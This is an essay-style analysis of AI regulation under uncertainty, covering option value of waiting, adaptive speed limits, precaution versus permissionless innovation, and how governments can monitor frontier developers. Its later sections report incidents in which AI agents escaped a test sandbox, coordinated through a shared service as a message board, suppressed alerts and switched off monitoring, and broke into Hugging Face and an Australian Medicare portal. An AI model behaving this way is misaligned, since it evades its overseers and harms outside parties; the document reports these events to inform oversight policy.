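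Suppose, as before, that in each period AI brings a gain of 10 if safe and a net loss of 40 if harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and society can withdraw it afterwards, adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of harm of about 32%. Between 20% and 32%, society should adopt the technology despite expecting a net loss in the first period, because it will learn whether the technology is safe.

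If society cannot withdraw the technology, both motives operate. At a 15% chance of harm the best policy is to adopt about 73% of the way in the first period and complete the rollout in the second if nothing has gone wrong. (These figures come from the model's payoffs. Two of the formulas in the draft of January 2024 appear to contain algebra slips and would give different numbers.)

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) studied an intermediate case, beta testing, and asked how the developer's reasons for testing differ from society's. Gans classes beta testing with laboratory work because it can give a warning before anyone adopts the system, while other economists count it as learning by doing. Under either label, a limited trial is often what a regulator needs, because it produces some of the evidence that only use can provide and exposes few people to the danger.

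Which assumption fits AI depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can show whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, but not what happens to wages when half the country's firms use it, so delay teaches little about the effect on wages. Loss of control is the hard case because laboratory tests for it are unreliable and a full-scale trial may itself cause the disaster. Learning by doing is a good argument for releasing systems whose failures would be small and visible, but a poor one for releasing systems whose first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

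### A cap that moves with the evidence

A company usually knows more than its regulator and has reasons to keep quiet, though the discussion so far has assumed that both know the same. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask what a regulator should do if it doesn't know what a company will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. They look for the rule that does best in the worst case, across all the ways the company might learn.

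The answer is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on additional research, and a hard quota on how far development may go. The quota addresses "weak optimism". Suppose the company gains 10 if its system is safe but bears only 10 of the 40 in harm if it is not. It will go ahead whenever the chance of harm is below 50%, whereas society would want it to stop at anything above 20%. At 35%, the company is hopeful enough to continue, although the public should want it to stop.

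A steady tax on research makes the company require more confidence before it continues, but this may not solve the problem. In the worst case, bad news arrives just often enough that each stretch without it leaves the company confident enough to pay the tax and carry on. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society's losses under such rules can grow without limit. A quota on research prevents this by eventually forcing the company to stop. Below the quota, the company pays no extra tax and can respond freely to what it learns. If even the company wants to stop before reaching the quota, society certainly wants it to stop too. A regulator that is also learning should adjust the quota as its beliefs change.

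In this model, information comes from development. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines this with learning by waiting. It assumes that a technology's level, such as how widely a company has deployed it, can rise but never fall. People may learn something when the level rises, when time passes, or only when both have happened, as with a side effect that takes years to appear in a large number of users. Raising the level risks locking in a dangerous technology, but waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

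They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the technology can grow in each period. To set the cap, the regulator works out what level it would choose in each period if it ran the company itself, using only the information it would have by then. The company pays nothing for staying below the cap and may not exceed it. For example, a regulator might allow deployment to double this year, then freeze it if accidents appear or let it grow faster if long-term studies are reassuring.

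Theorem 1 proves that no other rule in the model gives society a better guarantee. The guarantee holds however the company learns, as long as the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager than society to take the gamble.

The proof has two halves. One possibility is that the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't. The regulator could then do no better than choose the path itself, so no rule can guarantee more than direct control would deliver. It remains to show that the speed limit never delivers less. If the company moves along the cap, the result is the same as under direct control. If it chooses a slower path, let *F* be what the company gains by this and *S* what society gains. Because the company feels less of the harm or more of the benefit, Koh and Sanguanmoo can show that

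*S* ≥ *F*/*k*,

where *k* is a positive number that depends on the company's preferences. The company would not have slowed down unless *F* was at least zero, so *S* is at least zero too. The difficult part is showing that this still holds when the company slows down to keep its options open, in case bad news arrives later. They prove it for the last period and work backwards to the first.

A promise to enforce a rule in three years has little credibility if everyone can see that the regulator will prefer a different rule by then. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened, no replacement would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Theorem 2 shows that if technology comes in a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee. Other rules with the same guarantee must use the same cap, but some also reward the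 company for moving closer to it. Once the company had started moving toward the cap, the regulator would do better to cancel the reward, because the company would then stop earlier if it had doubts.

The model also covers the argument for slowing down to give researchers time to make a dangerous technology safe. If they can do this, and find it harder at larger scales, the regulator has to account for both when it calculates the cap, but an adaptive speed limit is still the best rule.

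### Rivals, measurement and the regulator's own odds

The model has one company and one regulator, with no foreign competitor who carries on regardless. In the invented example, suppose the government stops a system that tests find harmful, but with probability *r* a rival country releases a similar one anyway and everyone suffers the same loss. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × (2.5 + 6*q*(1 − *r*)). If *r* is 90%, the tests must catch about 46% of harmful systems for waiting to be the better choice, compared with 5% without a rival. A national speed limit can still be worthwhile if rivals are well behind, or if much of the harm would fall on the country where the system runs. Otherwise its value depends heavily on coordination abroad.

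The regulator in the model can also see the technology's level at any moment. A real regulator has to choose something to measure, and that measure can go out of date. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that a few months later DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind DeepSeek-R1, which was then among the best. A $100 million threshold would not have covered it. If capability can rise while the measured quantity stays level, a company can comply with the limit and still exceed the level of capability it was meant to prevent.

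A third assumption, which gets less attention, is that the regulator begins with a definite probability that the technology is harmful and understands how its own evidence bears on that probability. The speed limit is robust to the regulator's ignorance of what the company knows, but under deep uncertainty the regulator lacks both the starting probability and the understanding of its evidence. Two regulators who started with probabilities of 1% and 30% would set very different limits even though both followed the theorem. The theorem therefore supports using a cap that moves with evidence, but it cannot settle how high the cap should be.

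Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that where to set the limits, who should set them and how to enforce them are open questions. They also think the best-known call for restraint came too soon. This was the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Writing in June 2026, they observe that stronger systems had not caused significant harm since then and that scaling had taught people a great deal. This is a fair point about learning by doing, but a good outcome doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. In the invented example, scaling up at once turns out well 85% of the time, even when waiting was the better choice.

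### Permission, precaution and prohibition

Most people who argue about AI policy don't calculate option values. They start from a general rule about who should have to prove what.

Permissionless innovation puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Adam Thierer is the best-known advocate of applying it to AI. As Winter and Bullock describe his position, the government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but do little else. They find much to admire in this approach. Regulators have often failed to foresee how a technology would develop, and the American government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight than most attempts to plan ahead. People also learn about a technology by using it, so a country that forbids one may never find out which fears about it were justified.

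Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody was able to list, because it works by listing what could go wrong and taking precautions. She concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that governments should rely more on insurance and compensation after harm occurs, and write rules for particular uses rather than for AI in general.

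This is good advice for harms that a society can survive and pay for, but it does not help much with harms that would bankrupt the insurer or leave nobody to compensate. Insurers also have trouble setting a premium when nobody knows the odds, which is the situation Howell describes. Winter and Bullock make a similar objection to Thierer, that people who want no new rules usually assume, without saying so, that AI will not become very powerful. Hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market. Permissionless innovation therefore depends on a premise about what AI can do, and the evidence for that premise is no better than the evidence against it.

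In its strong form, the precautionary principle bars anyone from doing anything that might endanger the public until they have proved it safe, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The best argument for this is that the developer knows most about the technology and gains most from it, while everyone else shares the danger without having agreed to it. Winter and Bullock reply that the strong form ignores the harm that regulation itself can do, and they give nuclear power as an example. The principle also has trouble meeting its own standard, since nobody could prove in advance that a ban on AI would do no damage.

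The European Union uses a milder version that compares the downsides of regulating with the downsides of failing to regulate. It is much easier to defend but gives much less guidance. An optimist and a pessimist can both apply it honestly and reach opposite conclusions, because it requires them to weigh the downsides without specifying what those are. Winter and Bullock say it may be compatible with their own approach.

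A third version applies only to catastrophes. If human extinction would be an infinite loss, then even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it favours restricting AI, because authoritarian states would probably continue the research and AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both choices carry some chance of an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite either way and the two can't be compared. It is more sensible to ask which choice makes extinction less likely. Answering that requires evidence, but the argument is still right that convenience and profit should count for little against even a moderate increase in the chance of extinction.

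Winter and Bullock prefer their own rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. The historical record supports them, but it could hardly include a technology that wiped out humanity, the outcome that matters most, because nobody would be left to record it.

The strong form of precaution would prohibit frontier AI until it is shown to be safe. A legislature might ban the research altogether, or it might do as drug regulators do and allow only systems that developers have already proved safe. People who think a single failure could be irreversible have good reason to want this. Developers would also have more reason to pay for safety research, because it would be their quickest way to market.

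The rule's value depends on whether anyone can meet its standard. Drug companies can run trials on a few thousand patients because a bad drug harms only those patients, and because doctors know what a successful trial looks like. There is no equivalent for an AI system more capable than today's. Until someone devises one, a conditional prohibition is the same as an unconditional one, and Gans would add that it prevents the experience that might lead to a proof. Supporters can answer that researchers could still study today's models, and may learn more from years of such study than from another year of scaling. The disagreement is about *q*, how much we would learn while waiting. A designer who favours prohibition should therefore say what research will take place during it and what result would end it.

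### Does radical optionality cost almost nothing?

Winter and Bullock try to avoid choosing between these rules with their own strategy, "radical optionality", in which governments postpone most restrictions while building the ability to regulate well. Companies would report information about risks to the government and publish the less sensitive part, auditors would check their claims, and employees could report serious dangers without being punished. Governments would test models, hire experts and help companies protect model weights from theft. The strategy is radical because it would have governments spend almost unlimited money and political capital. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would repay the cost many times over.

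They say that the measures would place only negligible burdens on companies and barely affect innovation. The evidence for this is quite good in the case of reporting. By their account, a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details, but no affected company objected to the basic idea. The transparency laws in California and New York mostly require companies to publish documents they were already producing voluntarily.

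The claim is weaker for the other measures. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are less light-touch than reports, and that badly drafted whistleblower laws could help employees take trade secrets. They don't discuss how effective security slows research, since the surest way to keep an algorithm from spies is to let fewer colleagues see it. Government hiring also takes experts away from laboratories, though the numbers are small.

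Companies may also invest less before any rule exists if they expect a government to regulate. Gans cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. AI companies may respond very differently, and fewer patents can also mean fewer dangerous products. But Winter and Bullock want legislatures to reform liability law as soon as possible to give AI companies better reasons to avoid causing harm, and they cannot assume that this reform would leave investment unchanged.

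The burden of reporting and testing can fairly be called "small", but "almost nothing" understates the burden of the whole programme. When they announced the essay, Winter and Bullock claimed only that a class of policies improves safety without significantly hindering innovation, and they acknowledged that other safety measures do. That narrower claim is believable, partly because they chose policies that impose little burden.

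The strategy has a larger drawback than its expense to companies. Winter and Bullock's advice preserves the government's option to regulate later, but it doesn't guarantee the option in Koh and Sanguanmoo's models, which is not having scaled up a technology that turns out to be dangerous. A government could follow the advice perfectly, with excellent staff and full reports, and a developer could still do something irreversible in the second year. In the invented example, the government would have improved *q* and then not waited for the result.

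Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions are also hard to reverse. A country that chooses the wrong regulatory regime may keep it for decades. So each side is protecting an option that the other would give up. Which option deserves more protection depends on which mistake would be harder to correct, and that varies by measure. A temporary cap that expires unless the government renews it is much easier to undo than a new licensing agency, and both are easier to undo than the publication of a dangerous model's weights.

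Their argument about spending is also hard to limit to money. If a 5% chance of helping justifies almost any public expense, it is not obvious why the same chance would never justify slowing a company by a month. They treat innovation as the exception because AI's benefits may be as large as its dangers. That is a reason to weigh the benefits a delay would postpone, but it doesn't justify rejecting every delay.

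### Would governments use the capacity in time?

Capacity helps only if someone uses it. Suppose tests would reveal half of all harmful systems, but a government acts on the warning in time in only one case in five. The effective *q* falls from 50% to 10%, and the value of waiting in the invented example falls from 4.95 to 2.79. Waiting is still a little better than scaling up at once, but most of its benefit is gone.

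Winter and Bullock supply much of the evidence for doubt. They report that the American government and the EU are struggling to hire AI experts, partly because companies can pay many times as much. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and a proposal for federal testing of AI models had no serious chance of passing. The reporting rule that required so little of companies never took effect, because President Trump revoked the order behind it. They also note that institutions read exponential trends badly. The International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. Officials might make the same mistake about AI even if they received accurate reports.

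Winter and Bullock argue that because Congress is slow, it should not cancel state AI laws before it has something to replace them. That slowness is also a problem for a strategy of preparing now and legislating when the danger becomes clear. Their partial answer is that Congress could pass flexible laws in advance, with rules that take effect under stated conditions and definitions that an agency can update. They deliberately don't ask for wider emergency powers, since a government could use these against its opponents or a company it dislikes. Their fear is reasonable, but without such powers the strategy would give the government a great deal of information and little new authority to act on it.

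They also argue that people who want stricter rules should support these measures anyway, because a moratorium has no realistic chance in the near future. This is persuasive as advice about the next vote. Better information and better staff would improve almost any later policy, including a prohibition. But legislators may treat the preparations as the whole response and feel less pressure to do more.

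A government that doubts it can act quickly enough can change what happens when it does not act. Under radical optionality, development continues until officials agree to intervene, so every delay in hiring, drafting or voting favours the developer and could let a dangerous system through. Under an adaptive speed limit, the present cap stays in force until the regulator raises it, so the same delays hold the technology back and could keep a useful medical system off the market for years. Since either default can do harm, a legislature could let most AI development proceed by default and require explicit approval only for the few steps that nobody could reverse.

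## Monitoring and what the regulator must be able to see

A legislature that requires approval for a few irreversible steps has to know when a developer is about to take one. Other powers depend on information too, since a licensing office or court cannot halt a project it does not know about. This is the main argument for building monitoring before anything else.

Winter and Bullock add that officials learn to handle sensitive information through practice. An agency that starts collecting reports only when transformative AI is clearly approaching will make its early mistakes with the industry's most valuable secrets. Winter and Bullock also expect a well-informed government to be less heavy-handed in an emergency, which gives companies a reason to want it informed.

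However, information can prevent harm only if someone is allowed to act on it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that outsiders can observe what an organisation does, that a competent body can make it justify itself, and that this body can impose consequences. American regulation of medical devices that use AI meets all three conditions. The Food and Drug Administration reviews devices before sale and keeps a database of reported problems, advisory committees debate the evidence in public, and the agency can take a device off the market. A law that only makes AI companies publish documents meets only the first condition. Whoever designs the monitoring must therefore also decide what action each finding should trigger.

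### What has to be visible

| What officials need to see | What they learn from it | Suitable channel | How they can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and training runs | Who is building something large, and when | Confidential reports from developers and data centres | A capable model may need little computing power |
| Test results | What a model can do and how it behaves | Confidential reports with a public summary | The model behaves differently under test, or testers overlook an ability |
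| Unreleased models in use | What the most capable systems are doing now | Regular reports and evaluators on site | The rules apply only at release |
| Security of model weights | Whether thieves or spies could copy a model | Confidential reports and audits | Defences look adequate until someone attacks them |
| Incidents | Which safeguards have failed | Compulsory reports within a fixed time | The company has not noticed, or thinks the event minor |
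| Staff warnings | What managers have missed or left out | A protected route to a government office | Staff fear for their jobs |

Computing power is the easiest of these to count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations (Bello 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*). The number of operations measures the size of a project but is a poor guide to what the model can do, as DeepSeek's cheap and capable model showed.

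Officials also need test results that include more than a verdict. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University concluded that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a red line because they could copy themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. A regulator who received only one of these verdicts could not have known how much it depended on who ran the test. To judge the verdict, the regulator would need the method, a list of the tools the model could use and a sample of the transcripts.

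The American reporting rule that ended with President Trump's revocation would have covered part of the table. Under it, the most advanced developers were to report the results of their internal safety tests and the physical and digital measures that protected their model weights. The government needs to receive the details of those protections in confidence, because publishing them would help thieves.

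Models that a company uses but has not released are the hardest to see, and probably the most important. In a September 2026 paper that Bello quotes, Bengio and his co-authors warn that systems that automate AI research will first be used inside the companies, and that the automation could happen "without external visibility". Rules that apply only at release would not cover this internal use. China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them.

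Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a misaligned model could already have done serious damage inside the company, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which testing the model alone cannot reveal.

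METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whole companies in an exercise designed to run periodically, regardless of when models are released. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works towards an answer), and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public facts. A regulator could follow the same schedule without giving companies control over what it discloses.

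### How to find out, and what each method misses

Transparency rules make companies publish information, such as their policies for preventing catastrophes. Academics, campaigners and rival companies can then, at no expense to the taxpayer, look for flaws that a small agency would miss. But publication can give away trade secrets or help attackers, so the rules have to exempt some of the most useful information. Readers also cannot tell whether a company follows its published policy.

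A company can tell an agency more in confidence than it can tell the public. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers write a detailed safety framework and a report on how each model complies with it, and in some cases they send these to the European AI Office. The public then has to trust the agency to read the documents properly and keep them safe. Winter and Bullock think American states generally lack the capacity to do this and would leave detailed reporting to the federal government. A company's report can't include problems the company hasn't noticed, so even a capable agency won't learn about them from it.

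Audits can establish whether a company's policy is adequate and whether the company follows it. They take more staff time than reports and expose confidential information to more people, though some leading AI companies have asked for audit requirements. If the auditor checks only compliance, a company that follows an inadequate policy will pass. An auditor who hopes for more work from the company also has a reason to be lenient.

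Whistleblower protection costs companies little, because their only real duty is not to punish people for telling the truth. Winter and Bullock mention that companies may have to fight frivolous lawsuits from disgruntled former employees, but they consider this expense minor. The protection works only if an employee notices the danger, recognises it as serious and is willing to risk their career to report it.

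Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report lawbreaking, which is a poor fit for AI because a dangerous act may be legal. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Winter and Bullock point out that a company could probably have released a similar model to the public without warning and without breaking any law. American railway workers are already protected when they report any hazardous condition. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would also protect people who report "substantial and specific" dangers, even legal ones. Starting in August 2026, EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but generally not people who report a danger that breaks no EU law.

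Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company and use its internal systems. They can see more than any other outsider, including how a model behaves during training, and they can ask staff what a document means. But they see only what the company allows. There are few such experts, and after some months they may start to find the company's habits normal.

All these methods work best when secrecy is the only obstacle. Rost gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess the program if they had access. Frontier models are harder to assess because they may recognise a test and change their behaviour, and even full access to the weights and training logs doesn't solve that. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis,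 since it comes from six cases that one person rated.

Monitors can fail too. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A regulator should therefore ask how many alarms a company has and when someone last tested them.

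### What the state laws require

With no federal rule in force, American states have done most of the legislating. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. As enacted, it makes large frontier developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

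SB 53 also covers models used inside companies to some extent. Developers have to send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The companies make these assessments themselves, and the law does not require an independent audit of the summaries. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but has to find out about it first. The law also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock consider this protection quite limited, because it applies only to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing those risks. An engineer on another team who saw something alarming would have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

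New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and read their reports. The deadline is an improvement on California's, but the law still relies mainly on what companies say about themselves.

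Two other California bills deal with those who audit or certify AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had private organisations, approved by the attorney general, certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a legal defence in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, as introduced, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Compulsory registration of auditors does little if no company has to hire one. Legislators often change bills a good deal, so anyone relying on either bill should check the final text for whether audits are compulsory, who chooses the auditor and who pays.

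Illinois has added a third state transparency law, SB 315, which makes it harder for the states to harmonise their laws. Winter and Bullock think state transparency laws are a decent substitute for a federal one as long as the states harmonise them, because companies would otherwise spend their effort complying with slightly different forms.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, including an unreleased research model, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Its agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the following dates:

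| Date | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Agents begin using a shared internal service as a message board | No one, according to the report |
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to a test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The service fails late on July 4, and a second alert follows on July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken control of it, and shut it down |
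| July 7 | Tests resume | Leaders of incident response do not yet know how significant the messages are |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates, then contacts Hugging Face | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |

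OpenAI therefore had its first warning more than six weeks before the intrusion, and it admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face, the target, also noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose systems carried it out. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it contacted Hugging Face to have exposed credentials cancelled and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

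More data would probably not have helped much. About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and July 13. If someone had read a random 1% of their transcripts, the chance of missing them all would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. But a reader who opened one transcript might have seen only an agent asking for a file, which looks harmless on its own. OpenAI needed someone who could put the fragments together and had the authority to stop the tests. On June 27 it had an alert, an investigation and a correct explanation of where the activity came from, but the tests continued.

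A regulator who inspected models before release would not have seen the research model that did most of this, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. No outsider saw the signals of May and June at the time. Outsiders know about the events mainly from OpenAI's report and from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety group. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), gives the figure of 1,200 agents in a summary with the same title.

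Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, a period that includes the attack but not the warnings. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of who noticed what in May and June, the information that matters most for judging its monitoring. That account is easier to believe because it is unflattering to OpenAI. OpenAI also engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

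Readers on the forum LessWrong listed other limits of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They analysed so many transcripts that the AI use would have cost about $400,000 at list prices, and OpenAI paid for it. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case the AI analyst did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively.

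OpenAI could redact the report and could decline to invite the investigators again, so one reader concluded that nobody should call it independent. That is too harsh a judgement of the findings, because OpenAI invited the team back twice when its first data proved inadequate, and the investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The complaint about future access is stronger, because METR needed OpenAI's invitation, whereas air accident investigators don't need the airline's. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, in the week after OpenAI disclosed its part, METR had already called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst or at least review the findings.

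### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI system gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and Australia learned of it on September 10, 84 days after it happened.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew. It took between 44 and 74 days to find out, depending on which day in August it did, and Australia found out 10 to 40 days later. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery, like New York's, would have reduced the total to between 47 and 77 days. Such a deadline also gives more time to a company that looks less carefully, because the clock starts only at discovery. Regulators should therefore ask for two figures after each incident: the time from event to discovery and the time from discovery to notification. In the Hugging Face case, the first was about eight days, counting from the start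 of the break-in, and the second was about one day.

It also matters whom a company has to tell. A report to an office in New York or Sacramento would not have reached Canberra unless an official in that office passed it on. A separate duty to warn the owner of any system a model has entered would help the victim more than a faster report to the developer's home state.

The definition of an incident can also leave a gap. Under SB 53 as enacted, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could dispute whether either of these intrusions qualified. A law meant to give early warning should cover failures that hurt nobody, because people can learn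 from them before serious harm occurs.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both legal grounds are much older than frontier AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its testing, and he calls the July Hugging Face hack one of 80 known incidents. The Associated Press reports him as saying that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The suit can punish a monitoring failure, but it came four months after the intrusion, too late to correct the one it alleges.

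### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators with access like that of its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. By the end of November, Anthropic had gone much further than OpenAI toward keeping it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably:

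| Arrangement | People and time | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
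| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and redactions elsewhere |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms at Anthropic, which apply only to METR. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access later.

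Anthropic's other evaluator, Accenture, is harder to call independent. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Yet it will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do good technical work, but a favourable report from METR should carry more weight.

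The best evidence of a shortfall at OpenAI comes from an evaluator, Transluce. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce may examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish its findings about that model. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company should read them, but the public and governments will not see them.

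Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

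These restrictions would have mattered in June. A written record might have shown that responders investigated the alert and let the test continue, but Apollo would have had to talk to employees to learn whether anyone in the room had wanted to stop it. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo calls such rights essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and a regulator should insist on them, because readers can allow for a gap they know about.

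Under one of the other two agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR has also preliminarily agreed to a test of the company's monitors. Under the other, Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible groups when nobody forced it to, but concludes, rightly on the published terms, that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as support for a different promise, its commitments under September's White House accord.

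Staff may also have become more cautious. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, quotes one of them, Mikita Balesni, as saying former colleagues are afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but if staff believe Balesni, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals. A law that protected contact with approved evaluators would reduce the problem.

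Both companies choose their evaluators and can end the arrangements, so a government should not count on the pilots in a dispute, when the company would have most reason to withdraw access. The pilots are still useful for working out what access an inspector needs.

### Countries that cannot look

A country with no frontier developer of its own has even less information. Bello argues that the most capable models are often unreleased, and that governments cannot respond together to a dangerously capable model if they do not know it exists. She wants Canada and the EU to demand visibility jointly.

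The EU has an AI office and a legal code, but Winter and Bullock expect it to learn much less than the United States about the most advanced models, because most frontier developers are American. Published evaluations only partly fill the gap. Transluce's agreement, for example, excludes findings about internal-only models from its public report.

A government can make access to information a condition of selling AI in its market. This gives the EU some leverage even over models that are not for sale, because a developer that refused could lose EU customers for the models it does sell. Australia or Canada alone would have much less leverage, and a company might delay its products there. Developers also reasonably worry about sending secrets to dozens of governments with uneven security. An allied institute that already tests unreleased models could share its conclusions without the technical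 detail, if its agreements with developers allowed it.

The Medicare case suggests a smaller demand, that a developer warn a government when one of its models has entered the government's systems. This would be harder to refuse because the developer would not have to reveal how it built the model or what else the model can do.

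## Setting the triggers for action in advance

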